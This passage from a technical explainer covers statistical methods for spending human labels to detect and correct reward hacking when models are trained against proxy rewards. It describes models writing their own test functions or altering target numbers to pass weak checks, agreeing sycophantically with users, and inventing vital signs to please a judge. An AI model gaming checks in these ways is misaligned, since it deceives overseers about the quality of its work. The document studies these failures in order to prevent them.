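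More labels can't average out differences between training runs. Suppose the true reward varies between runs at the same cap with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting a gap of 0.04 between caps would then take about 98 runs at each cap, even if each model's true reward were measured perfectly.

Fitting a curve to widely spaced caps can find the peak with fewer labels. In the example, a developer could collect 100 labels at each of 0, 2 and 4 and fit a parabola. Those 300 labels would locate the peak with a standard error of 0.07, because the true curve in the example is a parabola. On the reinforcement-learning curve that Gao and colleagues fitted, with a = 1 and b = 0.25, a parabola through exact measurements at d = 5, 20 and 35 peaks at about 22 instead of 20. Setting the cap there would lose less than 1% of the peak reward, but on a curve with a plateau or a second peak, the estimate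 could be badly wrong.

Accepting a result close to the best also saves labels in other fields. *How Low Can You Go?* (Ganguly and Menzies, 2025) studied over 100 optimization tasks, mostly from software engineering, such as configuring a database. With a few dozen labels, simple methods achieved over 90% of the best reported results. The comparison with caps is loose because each label in that study gives the measured results of one configuration, while testing one cap requires further training and then many noisy labels.

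### Ruling out rare failures

A medical chatbot that gives dangerous advice once in 200 answers can have an excellent average score. To limit such failures, the developer has to estimate their rate.

If a model fails at rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent responses is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1% and n = 299, this chance is just under 5%. So if people check 299 responses and find no failures, the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%. For small p, this level of confidence requires about 3/p labels.

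Allowing one failure raises the requirement to 473 labels, and the developer has to decide in advance whether to allow it. A model also needs a failure rate far below 1% to have a good chance of passing. A model with a 0.5% failure rate has a 22% chance of getting through 299 checks without a failure, and one with a 0.1% failure rate has a 74% chance.

These figures assume that raters recognize every failure. If raters catch only four in five, 299 clean labels support a limit of 1.25%, not 1%. The figures also assume that the responses come from the model the developer will deploy, on the kinds of prompts its users will send.

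### Checking more than once

Suppose a developer tests ten checkpoints that each fail 1% of the time, using 299 labels per checkpoint. Each checkpoint has a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is 40%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the ten checks, leaving 0.5% for each.

| Claimed failure rate | Clean labels for one check | Clean labels for each of ten checks |
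|---|---|---|
| Below 5% | 59 | 104 |
| Below 1% | 299 | 528 |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 5,296 |

Ten checks at the 1% level therefore take 5,280 labels in total. A developer who needs a guarantee only for the deployed model can choose a checkpoint by other means, then check it once with 299 fresh labels.

Testing the checkpoints in order and stopping at the first failure also avoids the correction. An unsafe checkpoint can then pass only if the first unsafe one passes, which has at most a 5% chance. However, one unlucky early result ends the run.

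Developers may also want to look at the results as labels arrive, but ordinary confidence intervals are valid only for a sample size chosen in advance. Someone who compares two equally good models, looks ten times at equal intervals, and stops at the first "significant" difference will find one about 19% of the time instead of 5%.

A *confidence sequence* solves this problem. It gives an interval after every label, with a 95% chance that all the intervals contain the true value. The developer can then stop at any time, for any reason.

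One way to build a confidence sequence is to bet against each possible value. To test whether the failure rate is 1% or more, start with a stake of 1. Multiply it by 0.998/0.99 for each clean response and by 0.2 for each failure. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, the stake's average stays the same:

$$0.99 \times \frac{0.998}{0.99} + 0.01 \times 0.2 = 1$$

If the rate is higher, the stake tends to shrink. A stake that can't grow on average has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever reaching 20. If it reaches 20, the developer can stop and claim a rate below 1% with 95% confidence. Reaching 20 takes 373 clean responses, or 573 if one failure occurs. To get the confidence sequence, the developer runs a similar bet against every possible rate and keeps the rates that no bet has yet ruled out.

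This flexibility makes the interval wider. If the labels have a standard deviation of 1, an ordinary interval for their average extends 0.20 either side of the estimate after 100 labels, while a typical confidence sequence extends about 0.30. The sequence can still reduce the total number of labels, because the developer can stop early when a model is clearly good or clearly bad and keep labeling only the doubtful ones. But ten checkpoints are ten different models, so the developer still has to divide the permitted error among them or test them in order.

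### Why the best checkpoint looks better than it is

Khalaf and colleagues compare best-of-n sampling to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. Picking the checkpoint with the highest measured true reward has the same problem. If ten equally good checkpoints each get 100 labels, and the standard error of each average is 0.1, the highest average will typically be 0.15 too high.

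The selected checkpoint may still be a sensible choice, but its score is a biased estimate of its quality. Collecting a second set of labels for that checkpoint alone removes the bias. Gui and colleagues avoided it similarly, by splitting their prompts in half.

Noise can also make the true reward appear to peak and then fall when it doesn't. Gui and colleagues prove that when the proxy's errors follow a Laplace distribution, the true reward levels off as n grows but never falls. Yet when they simulated this case, some measured curves had their highest point before the end, even with 20,000 simulated candidate sets for each setting. They therefore count a decline as real only if a 95% interval for the drop excludes zero, using intervals wide enough to cover every possible location of the peak at once.

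By that test, the 6-point drop on mathematics problems with answer-only input was real (interval 3.2 to 8.8 points). The 0.8-point drop with the question hidden but the format kept could easily have been noise, since its interval ran from −0.7 to 2.3 points.

### Combining a few labels with many proxy scores

Proxy scores cost almost nothing, so a developer can score thousands of responses and have people label only a hundred. *Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses the unlabeled responses to sharpen an estimate based on the labeled ones. A later version, PPI++, estimates the average true reward as

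$$\bar{Y}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda\,\bigl(\bar{f}_{\text{all}} - \bar{f}_{\text{labeled}}\bigr)$$

Y is a true label and f is a proxy score. The bars mark averages, and the average labeled "all" is taken over the large unlabeled pool. The weight λ controls how much the proxy counts.

Suppose 100 labeled responses have an average true label of 6.0 and an average proxy score of 7.2, while 10,000 unlabeled responses have an average proxy score of 7.0. The labeled responses have slightly higher proxy scores, so their true quality is probably slightly higher too. With λ = 0.5, the estimate drops by half the 0.2-point difference, to 5.9. Adding 3 points to every proxy score would not change the estimate, because only the difference between the two proxy averages matters.

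If the pool is large, the best λ is the covariance between labels and proxy scores divided by the variance of the proxy scores. Chen and colleagues show that with this λ, the number of labels needed falls to 1 − ρ² times the usual number, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and label. A correlation of 0.7 roughly halves the number of labels, while a correlation of 0.3 reduces it by only 9%.

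In the blood pressure data, the best of three predictive models explained 26% of the variation and reduced the number of patients needed from 187 to 142. Melanoma was present in 1.8% of skin images, and the best classifier for it ranked images fairly well but reduced the number of labels needed only from 1,334 to 1,296. Proxy scores are therefore unlikely to save many labels when the aim is to limit rare failures.

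Another problem with very small samples is that the developer has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculate in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data and a very large unlabeled pool, PPI++ beats a plain average of the labels only if the absolute value of the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2). With 100 labels, the threshold is about 0.10. At zero correlation, PPI++ is always worse, though with 100 labels its variance is only about 1% higher.

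The greater danger is overconfidence, because choosing λ and computing the estimate from the same labels makes the reported interval too narrow. In an experiment on protein data with 20 labels, such intervals contained the true value only 87% of the time. Mani and colleagues recommend splitting the labels in two, estimating λ on each half, and applying it to the other.

Repeated checks during training make this harder. Most uses of prediction-powered inference in AI evaluation assume that earlier results don't affect which outputs get labels, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026). Methods that relax this assumption are recent.

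### Why the savings disappear at the peak

Under an exponential tilt, the true reward and the proxy have zero covariance where the expected true reward peaks, which is where the cap should be set. Their correlation is therefore also zero there, so using the proxy doesn't reduce the number of true labels needed. The table shows this for the normal-distribution example, with exact labels and a large pool.

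| Average proxy reward | Correlation between proxy and true reward | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.94 | 89% |
| 1 | 0.82 | 67% |
| 1.6 | 0.49 | 24% |
| 2 (the peak) | 0 | None |
| 3 | −0.82 | 67% |

Past the peak, the correlation is negative, and the method works again with a negative λ. Proxy scores therefore help most in detecting a cap that is far from the peak, which takes few labels even without them.

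Zero correlation rules out only a straight-line relationship. In the example, the proxy score r completely determines the true reward, which can be written as 1 − (r − 2)²/4. At the peak, the correlation is zero because the true reward rises until r = 2 and falls after it, and the two trends cancel. Chen and colleagues point out that a curved function of the proxy, fitted to the labels, can replace the straight line. This would remove all the uncertainty if labels were exact. If rater noise brings a label's variance to 1, however, the curve explains only an eighth of that variance, and the developer needs an eighth fewer labels.

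Differences between prompts can also preserve some correlation, because only the covariance within each prompt has to fall to zero. The proxy can still help estimate the overall average. It adds little when two models answer the same prompts, because that comparison already cancels out differences in prompt difficulty.

A judge that played no part in training can also stay informative at the peak, but the savings in labels may be modest. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences between chatbot answers 68.34% of the time. If each answer wins half the time, that corresponds to a correlation of about 0.37 and saves about 13% of the labels.

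### High-confidence RLHF

Instead of estimating the best cap, a developer can set a limit and refuse to deploy any model that doesn't convincingly meet it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add such a test to Safe RLHF, which limits the average harm score from a learned cost model. Their version, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

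1. Set aside some of the prompts for a safety test.
2. Train the model on the remaining prompts, using a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its average cost.
3. Score the trained model's responses to the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound on the average cost.
4. Return the model if the bound is within the limit. Otherwise return "No Solution Found".

The bound in step 3 is

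$$\bar{C} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

where the first term is the average cost of m responses, s is the standard deviation of their costs, and t comes from Student's t-distribution. For a permitted error of 10%, t is about 1.28 in large samples. The margin is then 0.02 standard deviations with 4,000 responses and 0.13 with 100.

A model whose true average cost is exactly at the limit passes the final test only 10% of the time, so training has to target a lower average. The pessimistic estimate does this by adding a multiple of the costs' standard deviation to their average. Chittepu and colleagues use a larger multiple than the final test requires, because a model can look safer on prompts used repeatedly in training.

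HC-RLHF guarantees that the probability of returning a model over the limit is at most δ, the permitted error. An unsafe model can pass only if the calculated bound falls below its true average cost, and the probability of that is at most δ. The proof assumes that the average of the costs is normally distributed, and the guarantee holds only while deployment prompts resemble the test prompts. HC-RLHF can also meet the guarantee by returning "No Solution Found", so it may not produce a usable model.

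Chittepu and colleagues used 72,000 samples for training and 4,000 for the safety test, and tried five increasingly strict limits. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest, but the researchers ran each setting only once. In 30 other trials, with a smaller model and datasets of 1,000 samples, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe model. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would support a failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just inside the permitted 10%. Every model in these trials passed its safety test, so they don't show whether the test would reject an unsafe one.

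The safety test relies on the cost model's scores, as the constraint in Safe RLHF does, so the guarantee covers only a proxy for harm. But the proof doesn't require a learned score, so people could label the held-out responses instead.

With human labels of "safe" or "unsafe", though, the t-based bound can fail badly. If people check 50 responses and find no failures, the standard deviation is zero, so the upper bound on the failure rate is also zero. The exact upper bound is about 6% at 95% confidence. Chittepu and colleagues also describe a bound based on Hoeffding's inequality, which avoids this error and needs only a known range of scores. But it is conservative, adding 1.7 percentage points to the measured failure rate with 4,000 yes-or-no labels and a permitted 10% chance that the bound is wrong.

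If a developer responds to a rejected model by retraining and testing until one passes, the chance of passing an unsafe model grows with each attempt. If five unsafe models each have a 10% chance of passing on fresh test data, there is a 41% chance that at least one passes. Reusing held-out prompts adds another risk, because the developer may start making choices that suit those prompts.

### No proven label count for finding a cap

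No published work appears to prove how many true labels are enough to find a proxy cap. Khalaf et al. and Wang et al. support their calibration methods with experiments instead.

The closest theorem assumes that the developer already knows the cap. It comes from Chittepu and colleagues' later work on best-of-n sampling, and it bounds the error in a multiplier calculated from a sample of prompts, with several responses to each. The scores again come from learned models. The bound is also very loose, because one of its terms grows exponentially as the KL weight shrinks. Even if the KL weight, the largest possible scores and the largest allowed multiplier are all 1, reducing that term to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt. The method worked with far fewer responses in practice.

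*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* gives a label count for a different problem, deciding which of two candidate rewards is the true one. It assumes an oracle that identifies the "hard" inputs, where the two rewards differ. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, and a comparison on a hard input gives the right answer 60% of the time. Cutting the expected loss to a twentieth then takes about 150 comparisons, but finding enough hard inputs requires drawing about 15,000 inputs. Without the oracle, the developer would not know which inputs to use for the comparisons.

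Any bound on the number of labels needed to set a safe cap would need some assumption about outputs that the labels don't cover. Gui and colleagues prove that a flaw confined to the top 0.1% of responses can change the true reward by at most 1% of its possible range for best-of-10, and by at most 63% for best-of-1,000. Labels that are enough to judge one optimization strength may therefore be of little use for judging a stronger one.

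Random labeling also uses most labels on outputs that optimization will rarely select. For best-of-64, 1,000 labels on ordinary base-model responses are about as informative as 31 labels on the responses it would choose. Better-chosen labels can be much more informative. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) reports large improvements with only 64 to 128 label draws.

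## Which outputs should the true labels be spent on?

True labels are most useful on outputs that training against the proxy will make common, and the base model may almost never produce them.

### Why typical outputs hide the proxy's worst errors

*How to post-train on a surrogate* works through a simple case. The base model gives one good output 99% of the time and each of 100 bad outputs 0.01% of the time. The true reward is 0 for the good output and −1 for each bad one, but the proxy scores the bad outputs higher than the good one. Labeling an output corrects the proxy's score for that output only.

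Suppose the proxy is right on 99% of the base model's outputs, and the 1% it gets wrong are bad outputs. If training multiplies the odds of a bad output relative to a good one by 200, bad outputs will make up 67% of what the trained model produces.

If the developer first labels 7,100 outputs from the base model, only about 71 of them are bad. Some of those are repeats, so the labels correct about half of the 100 errors. Training then favors the bad outputs that nobody labeled, and the model still gives a bad output about half the time.

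The researchers prove a general version. With K bad outputs that have a total base probability of ε, labels from the base model leave errors uncorrected, with probability at least 1 − δ, for any number of labels up to

$$\frac{K}{2\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{K}{8\log(1/\delta)}$$

For K = 100, ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is about 7,100 labels. The theorem guarantees that at least 12 errors remain, which is enough to make a fifth of the trained model's outputs bad in this example. Correcting all 100 with 95% probability would take about 76,000 base-model labels.

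The researchers' alternative, *envelope sampling*, corrects all the errors with probability at least 1 − δ after 2(K + 1) log(K/δ) labels, or about 1,540 here.

### How envelope sampling chooses outputs

The method comes from a bound on *regret*, which is how far the model trained on the corrected proxy falls short of one trained on the true reward. The comparison uses the average true reward minus the usual KL penalty. Write T for the true reward, r̂ for the corrected proxy, m for the strength of the exponential tilt, and q for the distribution that supplies the outputs to label. Then

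$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \frac{m}{2}\; C(q)\; \mathrm{Var}_q(T - \hat r)$$

The variance is the *recalibration error*, the error that remains in the corrected proxy on outputs drawn from q. A constant error contributes nothing.

The *coverage factor* C(q) is the largest ratio of an output's probability under a tilted model to its probability under q. The maximum is taken over all outputs and all tilted models whose reward is a mixture of r̂ and T. In the example, training against the uncorrected proxy raises each bad output's probability from 0.01% to 0.67%, so the coverage factor for base-model labels is at least 67.

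The proof starts from the fact that regret exactly equals m times a weighted sum of the variance of T − r̂ under those tilted models, with weights that add up to one half. No output is more than C(q) times as likely under any of these models as under q, so replacing each model with q can understate the variance by at most a factor of C(q).

More labels can reduce the recalibration error, but the coverage factor depends on which outputs the developer labels. The developer doesn't know T, so the researchers assume that both T and r̂ lie in a set of rewards close to the proxy. For each output, they take the highest probability that any model trained on a reward in this set could give it. Scaling these values to sum to one gives the *envelope distribution*.

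The envelope distribution has the smallest possible worst-case coverage factor. For any distribution q, the largest ratio of envelope value to q is at least the average ratio under q, which equals the sum of the envelope values. With the envelope distribution, every ratio equals this sum.

The formula for the envelope is simple if the set limits both the variance of the proxy's error and its range. Let p be an output's probability under the *proxy-optimized model*, which is the model trained against the uncorrected proxy. The most favorable reward in the set raises that output's score alone, by an amount σ, and this multiplies the output's odds by e^{mσ}:

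$$\bar\pi = \frac{p\,e^{m\sigma}}{p\,e^{m\sigma} + 1 - p}$$

Here σ is at most S, the limit on the error's range. If the odds of every output increase tenfold, a p of 0.1% rises to 0.99%, nearly ten times as high, while a p of 50% rises only to 91%. The envelope therefore shifts labels towards outputs that the proxy-optimized model still produces rarely.

*Rejection sampling* draws from this distribution in three steps:

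1. Train a model against the uncorrected proxy and generate outputs from it.
2. Calculate p for each output from the model's token probabilities.
3. Keep each output with probability π̄/p divided by its largest possible value, e^{mS}.

If the proxy-optimized model gives one output half the time and divides the other half among 500 rare outputs, a developer using a factor of 10 keeps 18% of the samples of the common output and 99% of the samples of the rare ones. The common output's share of the labels then falls from 50% to 16%.

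Rejection becomes impractical when mS is large. In one small simulation, it would have needed about 240,000 draws for each output it kept. The researchers instead train a model on the proxy plus a bonus for rare outputs. This worked in small settings where they could calculate the envelope exactly, but they have not shown that it works for full language-model outputs.

### Does the envelope beat sampling from the proxy-optimized model?

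A simpler option is to label the proxy-optimized model's outputs without rejecting any. In the example with 100 bad outputs, about 1,130 labels would be enough to correct every error with 95% probability, so the envelope's reweighting is not essential there.

The researchers compared the options on a sycophancy task. A language model answered trivia questions after the user suggested a wrong answer, choosing between the correct answer and the user's. The proxy was a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. Optimizing against a 9-billion-parameter judge raised the model's error rate from 3.1% to 45.0%.

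After 256 labels on outputs from the base model, the error rate was still 37.0%. With labels on outputs from the envelope, it fell to 23.1% after 64 labels, 9.7% after 128 and 2.3% after 256. Labels on outputs from the proxy-optimized model did nearly as well, with error rates of 10.1% after 128 and 3.3% after 256. Results were similar with a 27-billion-parameter judge, where the error rate after 256 labels was 33.5% for the base model, 4.8% for the proxy-optimized model and 2.1% for the envelope.

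The label counts make the difference look larger than it would be in practice. The 58 questions had only 116 possible answers, so a developer could have labeled every answer once with fewer than half of the 256 labels. When repeated draws are counted only once, the error rate for the smaller judge after 58 labels was 40.9% with base-model answers and 21.9% with envelope answers. The researchers also calculated the tilted model exactly instead of training one.

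Their clinical-note task did involve training. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote notes from transcripts of doctor–patient conversations, and an 8-billion-parameter judge scored how complete the notes were. The judge gave credit for recorded vital signs, which encouraged the model to invent them. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal, but the judge gave full marks to a note that listed specific readings, such as a blood pressure of 120/80.

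GPT-5.6 Terra supplied the true labels in place of physicians. For each way of choosing notes, another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, read eight labeled notes and rewrote the judge's scoring rubric. The researchers then trained the note-writing model against the new judge, with three random seeds. The table shows the results after 64 updates, on 192 new notes for each trained model and 64 for the untrained one.

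| Source of the eight labeled notes | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, for comparison | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Base model | 15.1% | 0.589 |
| Proxy-optimized model | 0.5% | 0.680 |
| Envelope | 2.1% | 0.666 |

After 128 updates, the rate of invented vital signs was 19.8% with base-model labels and 1.0% with envelope labels. All the new rubrics discouraged invented readings, but those based on envelope notes gave them no credit, while those based on base-model notes only lowered or capped the score.

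Labeling eight well-chosen notes was therefore enough to prevent most of the damage. It did not clearly improve the model's notes, since quality after 128 updates with envelope labels was 0.658, well within the margin of error of the untrained model's 0.651.

Nothing in the table favors the envelope over the proxy-optimized model, and 17 of the 24 notes the two methods chose across the three seeds were the same. The settings also departed from the theory, because the researchers allowed S to go as high as 256 to get the acceptance rate they wanted. Both rewards ran from 0 to 1, so the range of the proxy's error could not exceed 2. In this task, S was therefore a tuning setting and not an estimate of the proxy's error.

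The envelope has a clearer advantage when the proxy has several errors of different sizes. In a simulation with four bad outputs, the proxy scored them at 8, 5, 3 and 1.5. The proxy-optimized model concentrated on the first, so labels on its outputs corrected that error and left the regret above 3.4. Envelope labels revealed all four errors and reduced the regret below 0.2 after 64 labels. A developer could also find the other errors by correcting the first and retraining, but each round takes another training run.

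The envelope also helps when the proxy *underrates* good outputs. Training moves the model away from those outputs, so its samples don't reveal the mistake. But the envelope can't distinguish harmful rare outputs from harmless ones. In the same simulation, removing 90% of the regret took 16 labels when there was one harmless output and 64 when there were thirteen. Real language models have an enormous number of harmless rare outputs.

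### Auditing where exploits gain most

Envelope sampling selects the outputs to label before the final training run. *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects them during GRPO training. Its proxy is a weak check that each response passes or fails. A stronger check stands in for the true reward and identifies *exploits*, which are responses that pass the weak check without solving the problem.

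GRPO standardizes rewards within each group of responses to the same prompt, and a response's standardized reward, its *advantage*, sets how strongly training reinforces it. If k of K responses pass and the rest get the same lower reward, each passing response has an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{(K-1)(K-k)}{K\,k}}$$

For a group of 16, the values are:

| Responses that pass | Advantage of each |
|---|---|
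| 1 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 1.68 |
| 8 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.56 |
| 16 | 0 |

An exploit that is the only passing response in its group gets more than six times as much reinforcement as one in a group with 12 passes. Checking it takes one label in either group, so a label prevents more harm in groups where few responses pass.

The reward given to a caught exploit also affects what the model learns. Suppose a pass gets 3.5 and a failure gets 0.5, and a group has four exploits and twelve failures. If each caught exploit gets 0.5, all 16 rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. Li and colleagues instead subtract the pass reward from twice the failure reward, which gives −2.5. This *reflected penalty* reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so each exploit's advantage goes from +1.68 to −1.68.

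At each training step, their method, *low-pass budgeted auditing*, works as follows:

1. Run the weak check on every response and count the passes in each group.
2. Set the label budget to a fixed share of all the passes.
3. Starting with the groups that have the fewest passes, apply the strong check to every pass in a group until the next group would exceed the budget. Check that group with a probability that makes the expected cost equal the budget.
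4. Give every caught exploit the reflected penalty, then calculate the advantages.

Suppose four groups have 1, 3, 6 and 10 passes, and the budget is 30% of the 20 passes, or six labels. The method checks the first two groups, which takes four labels, and checks the third with probability one third.

Li and colleagues prove that this order leaves the smallest total advantage on exploits if the value of a label doesn't rise with the number of passes. The proof covers rules that check whole groups, choose them only by pass count, and give every caught exploit the same reward. It concerns a single update, so they also tested the method in full training runs.

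### The coding and arithmetic tests

In the first environment, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, solved programming problems from LeetCode. It could cheat by writing its own test function, which the weak check ran. Training started from a model that cheated in 24% of its responses and lasted 40 steps, with three random seeds. The budget was 33% of passes, and all audited runs used the reflected penalty.

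| Which passes got the strong check | Exploits in the last ten steps | Labels per run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 0 |
| Single passes at random | 46–56% | About 2,650 |
| Whole groups at random | 36–52% | 2,451–2,714 |
| Groups with the fewest passes first | 0–0.2% | 1,314–1,385 |

The new order suppressed exploits with about half as many labels as either random method. It needed fewer labels partly because fewer exploits meant fewer passes to check. In the first five steps, before the runs had diverged much, 55–62% of its labels caught an exploit, compared with 44–46% for random groups. The labels reduced cheating but did not make correct solutions noticeably more common.

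Both parts of the method were necessary. When the researchers checked the eight lowest-pass groups at each step but gave caught exploits only the ordinary failure reward, exploits made up 46% of late responses. With the reflected penalty, the same rule reduced that share to 0.04%. A budget of 20% of passes worked in both runs, but 10% was too small, with late exploit rates of 40% and 45%.

In the second environment, Countdown-Code, a model must reach a target number by combining given numbers. Qwen2.5-3B could cheat by changing the target in its own solution file. With a 28% budget, low-pass audits reduced late exploits to 0.08%, compared with 50% for audits of random groups. The model trained with low-pass audits was also 5.3 percentage points more accurate on new problems, though this comparison used only one seed.

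Low-pass audits give a biased estimate of the update that a full audit would produce, because they never check some groups. An unbiased alternative checks passes at random and enlarges each penalty to make up for the exploits it misses. If each pass has a 28% chance of being checked, a caught exploit's reward drops to −5.94 instead of −0.8. Random checks also suppressed cheating in Countdown-Code, but accuracy on new problems was 6 to 12 points lower than with low-pass audits. Accuracy with a full audit was within about two points of accuracy with low-pass audits, so the loss probably came from the randomness of the large corrections rather than from the update they estimate.

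These results apply most directly to pass-or-fail rewards and to problems caught early. In some runs without the reflected penalty, cheating spread, and over 80% of exploits were then in groups where at least 12 of the 16 responses passed. Audits that start with low-pass groups would check those groups last. The strong check was also a reliable program that cost little to run. If an expert had to supply each label, about 1,350 labels for 40 steps would be expensive.

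A developer can get some warning that a label budget is too small. Li and colleagues used the starting model's responses to calculate whether the total advantage on exploits would be positive or negative under each audit rule. The sign correctly predicted success or failure in 33 of 39 runs. But the calculation needs labels for every passing response to about 1,000 prompts. One set of that size took 5,250 labels, more than a whole training run.

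### Correcting the reward with random labels

True labels on randomly chosen outputs can work well if training uses them to correct the proxy without bias. *Decision-Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, 2026) tested this with a 500-million-parameter model that solved arithmetic problems after seeing a classmate's suggested answer, which was right 30% of the time. The proxy gave equal weight to a learned estimate of correctness and a bonus for matching the suggestion.

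Training on the proxy alone lowered accuracy from a peak of 0.818 to 0.318. By the end, the model copied the suggestion 99.7% of the time. A KL penalty ten times as strong slowed the decline, and accuracy ended at 0.798.

Wang then checked a random 5% of the responses during training and replaced the proxy reward with the true label for those. This barely helped, and final accuracy was 0.320. Labeling 20% of responses raised it only to 0.448.

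Suppose a copied wrong answer has a proxy reward of 0.6 and a true reward of 0. Replacing the proxy in 5% of cases lowers the average reward for that answer only to 0.57, so copying still pays. The *doubly robust* estimator enlarges each correction to make up for the missing labels:

$$R = r + \frac{V}{s}\,(T - r)$$

Here r is the proxy reward, T is the true reward, s is the share of responses with labels, and V is 1 for a labeled response and 0 otherwise. The copied answer gets 0.6 when it has no label and 0.6 − 20 × 0.6 = −11.4 when it does. Its average reward is 0.95 × 0.6 − 0.05 × 11.4 = 0, which is its true reward. The average equals the true reward for any proxy, however wrong, as long as the responses to label are chosen at random.

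A better proxy makes the corrections smaller and the reward less noisy. The variance of the reward for a given response is (1/s − 1)(T − r)², or 6.8 for the copied answer. One version of the method therefore recalibrated the proxy on the labels collected so far, and labeled more responses where the proxy had been less reliable.

| Training reward | Labels during training | Setup labels | Final accuracy | Average accuracy during training |
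|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy only | 0 | 4,096 | 0.318 | 0.406 |
| True label replaces proxy, 5% | 1,242 | 4,096 | 0.320 | 0.423 |
| Doubly robust, 5% | 1,263 | 4,096 | 0.965 | 0.938 |
| Doubly robust, recalibrated, 5% | 1,288 | 4,096 | 0.981 | 0.949 |
| True labels only, 5% | 1,288 | 0 | 0.975 | 0.901 |
| True label for every response | 25,600 | 0 | 0.982 | 0.967 |

The recalibrated method used 5,384 labels, about a fifth as many as labeling every response would require. This total includes the setup labels, which were used to fit the proxy's estimate of correctness before training. The proxy mainly made learning faster. The method that ignored it and learned only from the 5% of responses that were labeled reached nearly the same final accuracy with 1,288 labels in total.

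Training with 20% of responses labeled and no proxy used about 5,060 labels and averaged 0.936, so the recalibrated proxy was still slightly faster for a similar total number of labels. An existing proxy is therefore worth correcting, but this experiment gives little reason to use thousands of labels to build one. The model could already solve about four in five problems, and a proxy may be more valuable when correct answers are rare.

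Random labeling worked because the sample came from the model's current responses, so it included more cases of copying as copying became more common. A sample of this size could still miss rare but severe flaws.

### Correcting a proxy and capping it

A cap leaves the proxy's errors in place. Envelope sampling, low-pass audits and the doubly robust estimator are meant to remove them from the training reward, so that training can continue past the old proxy point. A perfect correction would make a cap unnecessary. But a corrected proxy usually still has some errors, and any cap on it needs a new value because the old proxy point applies to the uncorrected scores.

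The labels that correct a proxy can also help set that cap. Wang used saved labels to pick the best of nine checkpoints from each of 39 training runs. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward lost 0.129 in accuracy compared with choosing the best one. With 64 labels divided evenly among the nine checkpoints, choosing by the average of the labels alone lost 0.068, and adding the proxy through the doubly robust estimator reduced the loss to 0.028. With 256 labels, the loss fell to 0.015. The chosen checkpoint's average proxy reward could then serve as a cap for later runs.

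Spending more labels on the leading checkpoints did not help, and at 64 labels the loss was slightly higher, at 0.032. Most of the 39 runs had not overoptimized, so their later checkpoints were about equally good. The average losses would probably be larger if every run had a sharp peak.

Labels from a targeted sample must be adjusted before they can be used to set a cap. The model in the earlier example gives one common output half the time and one of 500 rare outputs the rest of the time. If the common output has a true reward of 1 and the others have 0, the model's average is 0.5, but the average over envelope labels is 0.16. Weighting each label by the inverse of its acceptance probability restores the correct average.

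This adjustment doesn't work for low-pass audits, because they never check the groups with the most passes in a batch, and weighting can't correct for outputs that had no chance of being labeled. A developer who uses these audits should reserve some labels for randomly chosen groups. In these environments, a response that fails the weak check also fails the strong one, so checking all of a group's passes gives the true reward of every response to that prompt. The covariance test can then use the whole group to estimate whether further training on the weak check would help.

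## When does a proxy held at its cap still lose true reward?

A cap fixes the average proxy reward and nothing else. In the normal-distribution example, a response with proxy reward r has a true reward of r − r²/4. If a policy's proxy rewards average 2 and have variance V, its average true reward is

$$2 - \frac{V + 4}{4} = 1 - \frac{V}{4}$$

A cap of 2 puts no limit on V, so policies that meet it can give very different results:

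| Policy | Average proxy reward | Variance | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential tilt with a multiplier of 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Even mixture of tilts that average 0 and 4 | 2 | 5 | −0.25 |
| 1% of responses score 200, the rest 0 | 2 | 396 | −98 |

The proxy point of 2 therefore depends on the training path, here the sequence of exponential tilts, as well as on the proxy. Suppose training instead sent a growing share of requests to the tilt whose proxy reward averages 4 and the rest to the base model. Both policies have an average true reward of −0.25, so the average proxy reward would rise from 0 to 4 with no change in the average true reward, and this path would have no proxy point.

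In practice, developers reuse caps from one optimization path on another. The caps that Moskovitz and colleagues found in runs without a KL penalty still worked fairly well with methods that minimize KL divergence, but the cap that Dai and colleagues set did not keep the gold reward steady.

### Why the KL term rules out the mixture

Take any policy π whose average proxy reward equals the cap, and let π_m be the exponential tilt with the same average. For each response, the logarithm of π_m/π₀ is m times the proxy reward minus a constant, so it has the same average under both policies. It follows that

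$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_m) + \mathrm{KL}(\pi_m\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

The first term on the right is zero only if π is the tilt. Minimizing KL divergence at the cap therefore selects the tilt rather than the mixture. In the example, the tilt has a KL divergence of 2 and the mixture about 3.4.

Real training falls short of this ideal. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) uses samples from the base model to calculate the highest average reward achievable at each KL divergence from it. On a safety task and a summarization task, best-of-n came close to this limit, while PPO, GRPO and DPO (direct preference optimization, which trains on preference pairs without a separate reward model) stayed well below it. Each of these three methods had a larger KL divergence than the tilt with the same average reward, and by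 the identity above, the excess equals the trained model's divergence from that tilt.

A developer could estimate this excess at the cap without any true labels. A large excess doesn't prove that the true reward is lower, but it means calculations about ideal tilts may not describe the trained model.

### Averages over prompts and over time

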